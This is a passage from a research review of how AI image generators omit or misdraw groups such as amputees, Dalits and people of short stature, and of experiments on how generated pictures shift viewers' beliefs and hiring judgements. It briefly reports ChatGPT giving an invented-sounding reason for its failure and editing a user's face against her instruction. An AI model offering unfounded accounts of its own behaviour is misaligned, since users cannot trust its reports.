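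### Does the setting decide who appears?

Together, these studies make it likely that a scene affects who appears in it and in what role. They give much less support to the idea that marked context determines the result. The only direct evidence for that is one example of a poet at a festival, and the examples of the rappers and the Ewe surgeon count against it. The disability audits mostly change the label on the person rather than the setting, and a prompt that includes "disabled" would be expected to produce disabled people. To test the effect of setting, an auditor would have to leave the group unnamed and compare different settings, such as a hospital ward and an office.

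Ferreira proposes a survey of which situations models treat as marked for which groups. The survey would need a measure of marking that doesn't depend on the generated pictures. Otherwise researchers could call any setting marked as soon as a non-dominant group appeared there, which would make the argument circular. They could first ask people in several countries which groups each setting brings to mind, and then generate the pictures.

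The prompts should differ only in setting, such as "a poet reading aloud at a cultural festival" and "a poet reading aloud at a book fair", and each picture should be generated in a new chat. About 50 pictures per prompt would usually be enough to detect a rise in non-White poets from 5% to 25%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 per prompt. Two settings would show only how those two differ, so the test would need dozens of settings, some marked and some not. At least two people should label everyone in the pictures, including people in the background, using crops that hide the setting.

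Even a clear difference wouldn't be enough, because real festivals and book fairs attract different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of poets at real cultural festivals and 20% at real book fairs are non-White. The odds are 1.5 at the festivals and 0.25 at the book fairs, a ratio of 6. A model that copied the world perfectly would show the same ratio. If the model's shares were 90% and 5%, the ratio would be 171, and the model would be overrepresenting non-White poets at festivals and underrepresenting them at book fairs, as the theory predicts. If its shares were 60% and 5%, the festival images would be accurate and only the book fair images would underrepresent non-White poets.

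## Accounts from people who were left out

The BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, published in October 2025, reported that former Paralympic swimmer Jess Smith had tried to make a smarter headshot with ChatGPT that summer. She uploaded a full-length photograph of herself and wrote in the prompt that she was missing her left arm from below the elbow. ChatGPT gave her two arms, or one arm and a metal device resembling a prosthesis, and rewording the prompt made little difference. The article also described Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye and asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a picture. ChatGPT changed her whole face and, she said, "evened out my eyes", even after she explained that she had an eye condition and told it to leave her face alone.

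These are the most direct examples of hindered participation. In each, a common tool failed a particular user at an ordinary task, and this hindered the user regardless of what other people saw or believed.

Bowman's case also requires no argument about baselines, because Bowman's own photograph shows that the result should have been the same face in front of a blurred background. An auditor who counts judges, by contrast, has to decide how many should be women. Under the six-part definition of Liu and colleagues, the photograph is the base knowledge, and a single output is enough to show erasure.

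Neither case includes a comparison. Bowman says ChatGPT changed her face "completely", so it may have redrawn the whole face, as it might have done for anyone. Redrawing probably makes a face more typical, and someone with uneven eyes would lose more by that than someone with even ones. This is a guess until somebody tries the same edit on photographs of many different people.

The practical effects seem to have been modest. Smith still had her photograph, and neither woman told the BBC that she had lost work because of the failure. Smith looked for another tool. A man who had read about her experience on LinkedIn told her that his app could make the picture, but it failed in the same way, and he didn't reply when she told him. She compares the problem to a public tap that the user has to hold down, which is awkward for her only because the designer didn't think of her.

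Two cases don't show how often this happens, and journalists choose striking ones. Smith is not alone, though. Amplitude, a magazine for people with limb loss, has complained of wildly inaccurate AI-generated pictures of amputees, and says that stock-image companies sell them alongside real photographs without distinguishing the two.

### Why ChatGPT kept adding an arm

When Smith asked ChatGPT why it couldn't make the picture, it answered that it didn't have enough data. That answer isn't evidence about the cause, because a chatbot can't normally look through its training pictures and count them, so it produces a plausible explanation instead. The explanation may still be right, since photographs of people with one arm are surely much rarer than photographs of people with two.

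OpenAI told the BBC that it had recently made "meaningful improvements" to its image model and was refining its post-training methods and adding more diverse examples. It didn't say whether tuning or data had affected Smith's picture. Smith tried again in early October, after the BBC had inquired, and got an accurate picture of a woman with one arm. The timing doesn't prove that the inquiry led to the change, and one accurate picture isn't enough to judge how reliable the new version was. Bowman was still having her problem when the BBC's report appeared.

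Part of the failure may have been unrelated to disability. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, asked ChatGPT-4o for odd pictures, such as a rabbit with four ears. It had three tries at each, and Davis described the mistake after each wrong picture. In November 2024 ChatGPT had failed 11 of these tests. In July 2025 it failed only four of those 11, plus one new test.

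None of the tests involved a disabled person. The closest tests asked ChatGPT to leave out a part that an object normally has. When Davis asked for a violin with no bridge in November 2024, all three attempts had a bridge, but in July 2025 the first attempt was correct. A bicycle with no wheels was harder. The first attempt in July still had a front wheel, and ChatGPT never got the chain right.

So ChatGPT generally tended to draw things with all their usual parts, whatever the prompt said, though this tendency had weakened by the summer of 2025. Smith's two-armed pictures fit that tendency. But that summer, when ChatGPT could already draw a violin without a bridge, she still could not get a correct picture, even with a photograph for it to work from. The problem may therefore also have involved something more specific to human bodies. This evidence is weak, because it includes only one correct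 violin and because editing a photograph is a different task from drawing something new.

A general weakness can still hinder some people far more than others. Failing to draw a four-eared rabbit is unlikely to affect anyone's job application, but adding an arm to a picture of someone with one arm could. A user with two arms may never discover this problem. Whether the weakness is general matters mostly for deciding how to fix it. If the main problem was that ChatGPT failed to follow unusual instructions, training it to follow instructions better would have helped Smith even without new pictures of people with limb differences.

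### Looking for oneself in fifty pictures

Researchers have also studied people's reactions, mostly using models that are now old. The interviews for *I don't see myself represented here at all* used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was current in 2023. The 14 interviewees were eight women, three men and three non-binary people from 12 countries. Each looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts describing them, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Bangladesh". They arranged 20 of the 50 in a diamond, with those closest to their expectations at the top, and explained their choices.

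A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets of images. A British woman expected roughly equal numbers of men and women but saw mostly men. A woman from Bangladesh saw so few women under "person" that she asked whether the prompt had been "man". Her second set showed women, but none from her Indigenous community. "We're small but we're there," she said. The interviews included at most two people from any one country, so they can't represent whole countries.

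One man from an Indian city was more forgiving. His pictures showed rural life, which he thought made sense because most Indians live in the countryside. But he had hoped for "a little bit of representation, maybe in 1-2 images".

Unlike the standards auditors use, his is that a group should appear in each set of pictures, whatever its share of the population. One or two pictures in 50 is far below a proportional share for city-dwellers in India but can be above it for a very small group. Suppose the Bangladeshi woman's community makes up 1% of the country. A model that matched the population would still leave the community out of a set of 50 about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To include it in 95% of sets, the model would have to show it in nearly 6% of pictures, and it couldn't do that for twenty such communities at once unless the developer spread them across each set. Her disappointment is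 good evidence that she felt excluded, but it doesn't by itself show that the model drew her community too rarely.

The researchers also encouraged people to notice absences by asking whether they saw themselves in the pictures. They acknowledge that women's absence from the "person" pictures came up partly because most interviewees were women. Each interview took an hour at most, and nobody checked later whether the anger or sadness lasted.

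In a larger exercise in the same study, which avoided personal identity, 133 online workers arranged pictures of "a person". Software had ranked one picture as the third most typical of the whole set, but 55 of the 74 workers who used it put it in the bottom two rows. A typical Stable Diffusion picture was far from what these workers expected a person to look like, although this doesn't show which groups they thought were missing.

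### Absences that a count would miss

Audits usually sort people into broad groups, such as "Asian" or "female". Many of the absences that people report are inside those groups.

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested prompts, and at a second meeting each person discussed four or five prompts, with four pictures per prompt. The pictures came from four models of the time, including early versions of DALL-E and Stable Diffusion.

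Sometimes the models failed to recognise the subject. Pictures of Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi love story about a young couple, showed only a man, dressed like a monarch. Sometimes the models substituted a more dominant culture, as when a prompt about Bangladesh's liberation war produced men in turbans who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. They also produced stock images of the region, showing the old city of Peshawar as a dusty street with a few rickshaws. An audit that counted South Asian faces could have missed all of these errors.

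Certain participants noticed absences that others did not. When asked for "a Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house", the models drew an upper-caste celebration. (Dalits are at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy.) A Dalit academic explained what was missing, while participants from other castes did not raise such problems. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants objected much more strongly than Indian participants to pictures that used India to represent the whole region.

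All 36 participants in Qadri and colleagues' study spoke English and 17 were academic researchers, so the team expects that the group mostly reflected the urban upper classes. The study would probably have found fewer failures without its Dalit participants, which is the best argument for asking the people concerned. A small panel can still miss a lot, since other groups that weren't included may have had complaints of their own.

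Counting one trait at a time also fails to show which combinations of traits are missing. In *Grillz on a hijabi* (2025), a study in which young people tried out image generators, one participant said that asking for a hijab kept producing people with white skin, a pattern that a count of headscarves alone would miss.

Newer models have similar problems. For a Microsoft-led study, *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked for three months with three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. A representative of each rated about 300 pictures from GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Some pictures left out people of short stature and showed people of average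 height instead. Another showed a woman of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard, but the Kenyan representative said she looked like a child in uniform. The stool also had no second step, so she could easily have fallen off.

An automatic check would probably have missed this, because the picture contained a short person, a stool and a blackboard. A follow-up, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), compared the representatives' ratings with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to score how well a picture matches its prompt. The agreement was 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13 for the three communities, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. A filter based on such scores could easily keep pictures that a community considers bad.

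Each community had only one rater. When the representative for people with vision impairments rated pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. Still, the ratings weren't just noise, since a model trained on each representative's earlier ratings predicted the new ones better than CLIPScore did, with agreement of 0.22 to 0.50.

### A poor picture or none

If a model draws a group badly, a developer could stop it from drawing the group at all. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) asked 35 people who don't identify as cisgender men or women to rate this and other options from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied).

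| What the model does with a prompt that names a non-cisgender identity | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Learns from more pictures of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Draws the prompt as it does now | 3.5 |
| Draws it, with a warning that the picture might offend | 3.0 |
| Ignores the identity, but adds a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
| Ignores the identity and explains why | 2.7 |
| Ignores all gender terms | 2.5 |
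| Ignores the identity | 2.0 |

Respondents rated every option that removed non-cisgender identities lower than leaving the models alone, even though the models of 2022 often drew non-cisgender people as stereotypes or in sexualised ways. One interviewee called not being represented "a way to quash us". The respondents rated written descriptions of policies, though, and might have reacted differently to actual pictures.

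Developers were already doing something similar through safety filters. DALL-E 2 rejected some requests for a portrait of a smiling transgender person stroking a dog on a couch, but accepted the same request with "man", "woman" or "person" instead. Ungless and colleagues suspect that the filter reacted to "stroking" next to a word about gender identity. Stable Diffusion blacked out pictures that its filter flagged as sexual. In the interviews about Stable Diffusion 2.1, eight of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" were blacked out, and the Venezuelan interviewee said she was "too mad to talk". An auditor who counted only the other 42 pictures would have found a woman in each and missed the omission.

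One question in the same survey comes close to Ferreira's third step. Respondents rated how severe the harms from image generators might be, from 1 ("no impact on lives") to 5 ("significantly hinders lives"), and the average was 3.3. They were imagining what could happen if businesses and schools used the models, not reporting how their own lives had changed. All of them knew something about AI, 30 of the 35 were white, and almost all lived in Western countries. None of the four people the researchers also interviewed was a transgender woman.

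Interviewees did say that the models already worked less easily for them than for cisgender people. Other groups have made the same complaint. In focus groups for *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 disabled people discussed how much they had to rely on careful prompting to get pictures that were varied enough. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) advises users to keep rewriting their prompts, but acknowledges that this unfairly burdens marginalised people.

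None of these studies measured the burden, for example by counting how many attempts different users need to make a picture of themselves at work.

### Disagreements about how to appear

Disabled participants often object more to how the pictures show them than to being absent. The focus groups in Mack kept seeing the same reductive types. In a community-led evaluation by Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025), disabled people helped write the prompts, and Tian and colleagues summarise the results as stereotyped, inaccurate and mostly white. These complaints are evidence more of stereotyping than of omission, although a narrow stereotype also leaves out everyone who doesn't fit it.

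Thieme and colleagues instead asked what a good picture would look like. The representatives chose photographs of their own communities and explained why they liked them. One showed two girls in school uniform using digital Braille devices. The representative who chose it wanted to challenge the belief that education is wasted on blind children, and he insisted that pictures should show people's hands on the device. Another photograph showed footballers of short stature during a game.

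People of average height often stare at people with dwarfism. The American representative said she would feel validated if some generated pictures still showed this, because acceptance is "not yet perfect". A developer who removed all signs of exclusion out of respect would leave out part of her life.

Members also disagreed among themselves. At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 blind and partially sighted people from the city worried that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes. But they also saw that leaving those pictures out would silence rural members, none of whom were there. Their representative proposed consulting rural members and looking for a compromise. He had assumed blind people didn't farm, but on visits to the countryside he met many who did and added farming to the collection.

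A group's own spokespeople can therefore leave out some of its members, with good intentions and for the sake of the group's image. Asking "the community" gives the decision to people who know the group better, but someone still has to decide who speaks for the farmers.

Having a say had the strongest personal effect in the study. The American representative called it "truly a life changing opportunity" to choose how her community would appear and which words would describe it. This resembles participation in Fraser's sense, where people take part as peers. But the effect came from three months of paid work with a research team, so it doesn't show that seeing better pictures would affect other members of her community in the same way.

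### Reasons to stay out

Some people doubt that inclusion is worth having. In the South Asian focus groups, a participant from Pakistan wondered whether "it's better to just opt out", because so much of the existing material reflects dominant groups that a model could never be fair. After a model failed to draw a kalamkari print, a traditional Indian textile, an Indian participant argued that success could be worse, because cheap copies might push the people who make such prints further into obscurity.

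Others worry about the pictures developers would need in order to include them. In the survey by Ungless and colleagues, the most popular option was more training pictures, but some respondents feared that a labelled collection of transgender people would be dangerous, and several mentioned software for recognising trans people. Members of the disability organisations asked whether someone could use their photographs for bullying, or whether their faces might appear in generated pictures. Some people accept such risks, including the people with limb loss who offer pictures of their daily lives for training in Ottobock's *Dear AI*.

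Most of these worries are about being in the data rather than appearing in the pictures. But people may also want to choose when a trait is visible. Thieme and colleagues cite research on avatars in which some disabled people showed their disability in some settings and played it down in others. By that standard, a tool that evened out Bowman's eyes at her request would be working as it should, but she had asked it not to.

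Nobody in these studies asked for their group to be left out of generated pictures altogether. This is only weak evidence that few people want that, because all the participants had agreed to discuss image generators, and people who want nothing to do with the technology would probably have declined.

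## Experiments on people who see the images

To test whether pictures change people's ideas about women, researchers randomly assign people to see different sets of pictures and then ask everyone the same question. Interviews can show that pictures made a woman feel excluded, but not whether they changed anyone else's views. A few teams have run such experiments with AI-generated pictures, usually asking the question within minutes of showing them.

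### Six pictures and a percentage

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four such experiments with adults in the United States. In the experiment on race, each participant looked at six generated pictures of people in one job: chefs, dietitians or journalists. Participants noted each person's age, gender and race, then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are White. Some participants saw six White people, while others saw one person from each of six races, including one White person.

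The experiment on gender worked the same way, with pictures of accountants, mathematicians and tailors. Participants saw either six men or three men and three women, and estimated the percentage of men in the job. The other two experiments asked how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. The researchers planned for samples of 135 people, and another 135 answered each question without seeing any pictures.

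In all four experiments, people who saw a mixed set of pictures gave lower estimates than people who saw none. In three of them, people who saw a uniform set gave higher estimates than people who saw none. In the fourth, on race, seeing six White faces made no significant difference to the estimated share of White people.

That exception matters for Ferreira's argument, which is about the effects of leaving a group out rather than adding it back. People thought of the jobs as more male when women were left out, but leaving out everyone who wasn't White had no detectable effect.

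The difference may arise because the uniform set is closer to what viewers already expect. Suppose someone thinks 70% of chefs are White, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had met 20 chefs, 14 of them White. If they count six pictures of White chefs as six more meetings, their estimate rises seven points, to 20 out of 26, or 77%. If only one of the six pictured chefs is White, it falls 12 points, to 15 out of 26, or 58%. People presumably give invented chefs less weight than real ones, which would shrink both changes. But leaving out a group that viewers already think is rare will generally change their estimates little.

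### Whether a lower estimate is less biased

AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the mixed sets reduced people's biases and the uniform sets increased them. They use the answers of people who saw no pictures as the baseline and treat a lower estimate as an improvement, but an estimate can also be too low. Suppose 60% of chefs are White and people who see no pictures guess 62%. A mixed set that lowers the guess to 50% would increase the error from two points to ten.

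This could easily happen with the question about race, because one White person in six is far below the White share of the US population on any definition. US labour statistics count many Hispanic people as White, while the experiment's pictures showed Latino people as a separate group, so participants may have had either definition of White in mind.

"Bias" is a better word for the results on gender, at least for accountants. Women hold more than half of American accounting jobs, so people who think most accountants are men are already wrong, and seeing six pictures of men makes their error worse. Most mathematicians are men, however, so the same fall in the estimated share of women could make an estimate more accurate for one job and less accurate for another.

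Leaving a group out of images can make people's beliefs more accurate. When Richter and colleagues asked Americans how many chief executives out of ten are men, the average answer was eight, one fewer than the real figure for Fortune 500 companies. Seeing ten pictures of chief executives, all of them men, would probably bring these people's estimates closer to the real figure. Someone might still want the estimates to be lower, perhaps to encourage women to apply, but that is a different aim from making people less biased.

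People mostly prefer pictures that match their own estimates, so generated pictures that change those estimates may also lead people to prefer the mix they have been seeing. Richter and colleagues leave this possible feedback loop to future research. Some people also want more uniformity than they think exists. 14% of participants chose a picture showing only the majority gender, although they had said that both genders belonged to the category.

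### Choosing the financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 100 people 100 screens each. Every screen had photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). On each screen, participants clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager.

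Half of the participants then saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Of the managers pictured, 85% were White men, 11% White women, 3% non-White men and 1% non-White women. Participants saw 100 screens of three pictures each, with each screen shown for 1.5 seconds. The other participants saw abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the original task.

| Person chosen | Before the generated managers | After them | Change, in points | Change in the fractal group |
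|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | −1.0 | +2.5 |

White men gained about seven points from two and a half minutes of pictures, measured against the fractal group. The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.46 (the difference between the two groups divided by the spread of individual results). With only 50 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from one to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

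The change probably made participants' choices less accurate. In the US figures that Glickman and Sharot cite, 44.3% of financial managers are men. If the racial mix is similar among men and women, White women are the largest group of financial managers in the US, yet participants chose a White woman only about 15% of the time.

This experiment also comes closest to showing an effect of omission. Asian and Black women together lost 5.9 of the seven points compared with the fractal group, and only one in 100 generated managers was a non-White woman. White women, who appeared in 11 out of 100 pictures, lost almost nothing. This is what one would expect if people stop thinking that a group belongs in a job when they don't see it there.

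But non-White men were nearly as rare in the pictures, and Asian men showed no loss. Much of the loss for Black women arose because the group that saw fractals chose them more often the second time, which may be chance. Fractals are also a weak comparison, because looking at any financial managers for two and a half minutes might bring the stereotype to mind. Only a group that saw a mixed set of managers could rule this out.

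### Pictures from a search engine

Search results have had a similar effect. In Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), *Online images amplify gender bias*, 423 Americans used Google to look up 22 occupations each. One group found and uploaded a picture of each occupation, and another found a passage of text in Google News. A control group instead searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

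The picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than either other group's, or three percentage points if the scale is read as a share of men and women. The difference was much larger for some occupations. "Model", for example, averaged −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

Reading text made no detectable difference, probably because many of the texts didn't mention gender. When participants uploaded a text that specified a gender, their ratings were still weaker than those of participants who uploaded a gendered picture (0.35 against 0.41).

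Female-typed jobs also came to seem more female, so the effect applies to men missing from pictures of models as well as to women missing from pictures of engineers. Participants chose which pictures to upload, so their uploads partly reflect what they already believed. This makes it hard to say how much any particular gap in the pictures contributed to the effect, but the comparison between groups is still valid because participants were randomly assigned to search for pictures or not.

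Google's pictures were also less lopsided than the output of many image generators. Across 685 occupations, they averaged about 57.5% men, compared with 54% in US labour statistics. A generator that draws no women for a job might have a larger effect, but none of these experiments tested whether the effect grows with the size of the gap.

### Knowing that a picture is AI-generated

AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. People might learn less from a picture if they know that the person in it doesn't exist, but the two groups' estimates didn't differ significantly. If each group had 135 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.34, or about seven percentage points if individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. A smaller effect of the label could easily have gone unnoticed.

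In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the label made a large difference. Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their minds 33% of the time if they knew the answer came from AI, but only 17% of the time if the researchers had told them it came from another person. The label may have mattered here, but not with pictures, because the AI was answering a question with a right answer, whereas a picture of a chef doesn't state how many chefs are White.

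Labeling a picture as AI-generated can also change how fair it seems. In an experiment with 495 people, Messingschlager and Appel found that participants thought pictures of college students were less biased when they believed AI had made them. The label did not make pictures of older people seem less biased, and participants reported more moral outrage at those pictures when they believed AI, rather than a human, had made them. Preliminary results described by bidt suggest that people generally see AI systems as fairer than human creators.

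Trust of this kind could make an omission harder to notice, but even someone outraged by a set of pictures can come away with a changed idea of who does the job. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults. People made fewer biased choices when they had less stereotypical content to choose from, but awareness alone didn't stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

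### Attractive faces and the next job candidate

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring experiment that came closer than the experiments on estimates and choices to showing whether generated pictures affect how people treat a real person.

One study first audited 27 image generators, using prompts that never mentioned looks. A group of 550 Americans rated the attractiveness of faces in a sample of the generated pictures and in photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, while faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged higher, between 3.43 and 5.16. Software that scores attractiveness also gave generated White faces higher scores than generated Black ones, and the gap was larger than among photographs. The software's scores agreed only moderately with the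 human ratings, so the racial gap is less certain than the gap between generated faces and photographs.

In the experiment, 570 Americans evaluated applicants for a customer service job. Everyone began with the same four applicants and then rated 20 more. The researchers varied the faces of eight of these 20. One group saw photographs of real people, another saw retouched versions of the same photographs, and a third saw attractive AI-generated faces. The other 12 applicants had the same real faces and written qualifications in all three groups.

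People who had seen the AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of those 12 applicants to an interview, while those who had seen the unretouched photographs advanced 77.4%. That is about one fewer interview for every 20 applicants. The first group also rated the 12 applicants as less hireable, by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and less trustworthy, by 0.17 points. Retouching the photographs had no such effect.

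Every group saw the same 12 applicants, presented in the same way, so the lower ratings must have come from the other faces that participants saw. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. An ordinary face can seem less appealing after a series of beautiful ones, and the judgement may spread to traits unrelated to looks. A general dislike of AI is a less likely explanation, because participants rated the applicants with AI-generated faces slightly higher than those with real ones.

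This is good evidence that generated people can lower the standing of real ones, but it isn't evidence about omission, because the researchers didn't remove a group and then check whether its members did worse. Both sets had four women and four men and included people of several ethnicities. However, the researchers didn't match the sets by ethnicity, and the AI-generated faces looked smooth and synthetic as well as attractive, so attractiveness may not be the whole cause.

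Plain-looking people are arguably a missing group too, since generators seem to leave them out. That would make the result more relevant, because the real applicants who followed the AI-generated faces were judged more harshly. But those eight faces averaged 5.75 for attractiveness, well above the average for even the generator with the most attractive faces, so their effect is probably larger than that of ordinary output.

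To test the effect of leaving women out, researchers could show participants one of two sets of equally attractive AI-generated applicants, one with women and one without, and then ask them to rate the same real women and men. If only the real women were rated lower after the all-male set, the absence of women from the images would be the likely cause.

### Anchoring and guessing the purpose

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number or example they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Someone who has seen images of six male accountants and must then estimate what percentage of accountants are men may start from "all of them" and adjust downwards, without having changed any lasting belief about accountants.

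Participants may also guess what the researcher wants. AlDahoul and colleagues' participants recorded the race of six people in a row before estimating how many people in the job are White, which made the purpose fairly obvious. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw a hundred screens of financial managers between two rounds of the same question, and some may have taken the pictures as a hint about the right answer.

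Alvero and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection. Participants evaluated job applicants throughout, and nothing prompted them to compare the real faces with the artificial ones. A participant who guessed that the study was about AI-generated faces would still have had no obvious reason to mark down the real applicants.

Researchers could reduce both problems by asking about something slightly different from what the pictures showed. For example, participants who had seen male accountants could judge a woman's application for a job in a bank. Researchers could also wait a week and ask about accountants in a seemingly unrelated survey. A bonus for accurate estimates would give participants a reason to ignore the pictures and rely on what they know.

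### Whether the effects last or add up

The best evidence that an effect outlasts the session comes from a study of search results. Three days after their searches, Guilbeault and colleagues' participants retook an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the picture group still showed a stronger association than the control group. The researchers call their results on implicit bias only suggestive because psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is. Immediately after the searches, the difference between the picture and text groups was also too small to distinguish from chance.

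Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long the effects they found last, but they did find that influence can grow with repetition. In the task with sad and happy faces, the AI system was biased towards "sad", and the share of participants' own first answers that were "sad" rose gradually from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. But those participants were given the system's answer on every trial, which is a much more direct influence than scrolling past a picture.

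In the hiring experiment, Alvero and colleagues found no clear sign that the real applicants did worse with each additional AI-generated face a participant had seen. With only eight such faces, though, the experiment could have missed a slow build-up.

The effects can't keep adding up indefinitely. If each two-and-a-half-minute session of viewing generated managers raised the share of choices going to White men by seven points, ten sessions would take it from 32% to over 100%. At some point people must stop responding, or the effect must fade between sessions. Between sessions, people also see real managers, films, news photographs and pictures from other generators with different defaults. Measuring the net effect would require an experiment lasting months that randomly changes the pictures people see in their ordinary work or browsing.

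Glickman and Sharot argue that even temporary effects could have large consequences because so many people use these systems. That depends on what people do while the effect lasts. An effect that fades within an hour will hardly change whom someone usually pictures as a judge, but it could still matter to an applicant whose photograph a recruiter sees right after a page of generated faces.

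## Studies of belonging, applications and career choice

Someone who never sees people like herself in pictures of a job might rule it out without applying, and then a recruiter's opinion of her would make no difference.

No published experiment seems to have varied who appears in AI-generated pictures and then measured viewers' sense of belonging, ambitions or choices. A few recent studies come close. *Leveraging AI-Generated Visuals for Enhancing Management of Career Orientation* (2025) randomly assigned 150 Indian secondary students to a careers workshop with or without AI-made videos, but did not vary who appeared in the videos. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) asked 470 Americans for their views on careers in art, but varied whether the art was attributed to an AI or a human. In *Contaminated Collaboration*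 (2026), 71% of essays by people who had used a gender-biased chatbot recommended a stereotypical career, compared with 45% in the control group. That study used text, and participants were recommending a career for someone else.

The best evidence comes from studies of search results, photographs, websites and a film. Most of it concerns women in science and technology, and much of it is based on what people say they feel or intend, which may differ from what they do.

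### Feeling out of place

Image search is the older medium closest to image generation, since both return pictures in response to a few typed words. *An Image of Society* (2021) reports that when half the workers in an occupation were women, women made up about 42% of the people in its search results. People of colour made up 16% of the results for an occupation where they were 22% of the workers. The researchers also showed people results with different proportions of each group and asked about their sense of belonging in the field. Both the mix in the pictures and the viewers' race and gender influenced the answers.

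In *Signaling Threat*, Murphy, Steele and Gross (2007) studied 47 undergraduates majoring in maths, science or engineering. The students watched a video of a discussion at a science conference, supposedly to help decide whether their university should host the conference. In one version, 75% of the speakers were men, and in the other, half were. Women who watched the mostly male version reported less belonging and less desire to take part.

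The paper reports that the mix of speakers didn't affect men. However, the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Women Affected by Male to Female Ratio in Math, Science and Engineering*, includes a suggestion that men might be attracted by the unusual number of women at a balanced event. If men also preferred the balanced event, some of the women's preference may have had nothing to do with belonging.

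The small sample is a bigger problem. With 47 students, there were only about a dozen for each combination of gender and video. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

McCarty, Kelly and Williams (2020), in *The impact of fleeting exposure to female exemplars of success in STEM*, tested a similar idea on more people. (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) In an engineering building with photographs of old graduating classes on its walls, an experimenter stopped passers-by so that they faced either the all-male classes of 1924 and 1925 or the classes of 1981 and 1982, which were 12% women. The passers-by then filled in a short survey, which gave each a score from 1 to 5 for threats to belonging, self-esteem,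 control and the sense that one's existence matters.

Among the 222 STEM students, women who faced the all-male classes averaged 2.12, compared with 1.83 for men. When the classes were mixed, women averaged 1.90 and men 1.91.

The second study used a mock website for a university science programme, with small photographs of 12 students, either all men or nine men and three women. It included 371 STEM students. Women averaged 3.94 on a seven-point version of the threat score after seeing the all-male site and 3.50 after the mixed one, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. Men's scores hardly differed between the two sites. In both studies, the key statistical test only just passed the usual threshold for significance, so the results need repeating.

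It isn't clear how many women are enough to remove the gap. Three women among 12 faces were enough on the website, but women who watched the conference video, where a quarter of the speakers were also women, still felt they belonged less than at the balanced event. A video of people talking may have a stronger effect than a row of small portraits, or the smaller study may be wrong.

About 41% of the people who saw the all-male website later said that it had shown women. On average, they guessed that 15% of the photographs were of women, when none were. This suggests that many people don't notice when a group is missing. McCarty and colleagues' results don't show whether the absence also affected women who never consciously noticed it, or only those who did.

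A place can also feel unwelcoming with no people in it. In a 2009 experiment by Cheryan and colleagues, cited by McCarty and colleagues, women were less interested in computer science than men when the room contained things like *Star Trek* posters and video games. The gap disappeared in a room with nature pictures and a coffee maker. In *Gender-Inclusive Design* (2018), Metaxa-Kakavouli, Wang and colleagues made two web pages for an introductory computing course with the same content but different styling. The masculine-looking page affected young women negatively. A generated picture of a computer lab could presumably have the same effect even if half the people in it were women, and an audit that only counts people would not detect the problem.

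Appearing in pictures can be worse for a group than being absent from them. In *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses* (2008), Fryberg and colleagues showed Native American students familiar images such as Pocahontas and the baseball mascot Chief Wahoo. The students had positive associations with such images, but those who saw them reported lower self-esteem than students who saw no image. In another experiment, students who had seen such images mentioned fewer achievements when they described their possible futures.

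*Frozen in Time* (Leavitt et al., 2015) argues that Native Americans face both problems, because the media rarely show them and then mostly show them as figures from the past. This is plausible, but the experiments support only the part about how Native Americans are shown. Seeing no picture for a few minutes did less harm than seeing a mascot, but that is little evidence of what years of absence would do.

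### Stated plans

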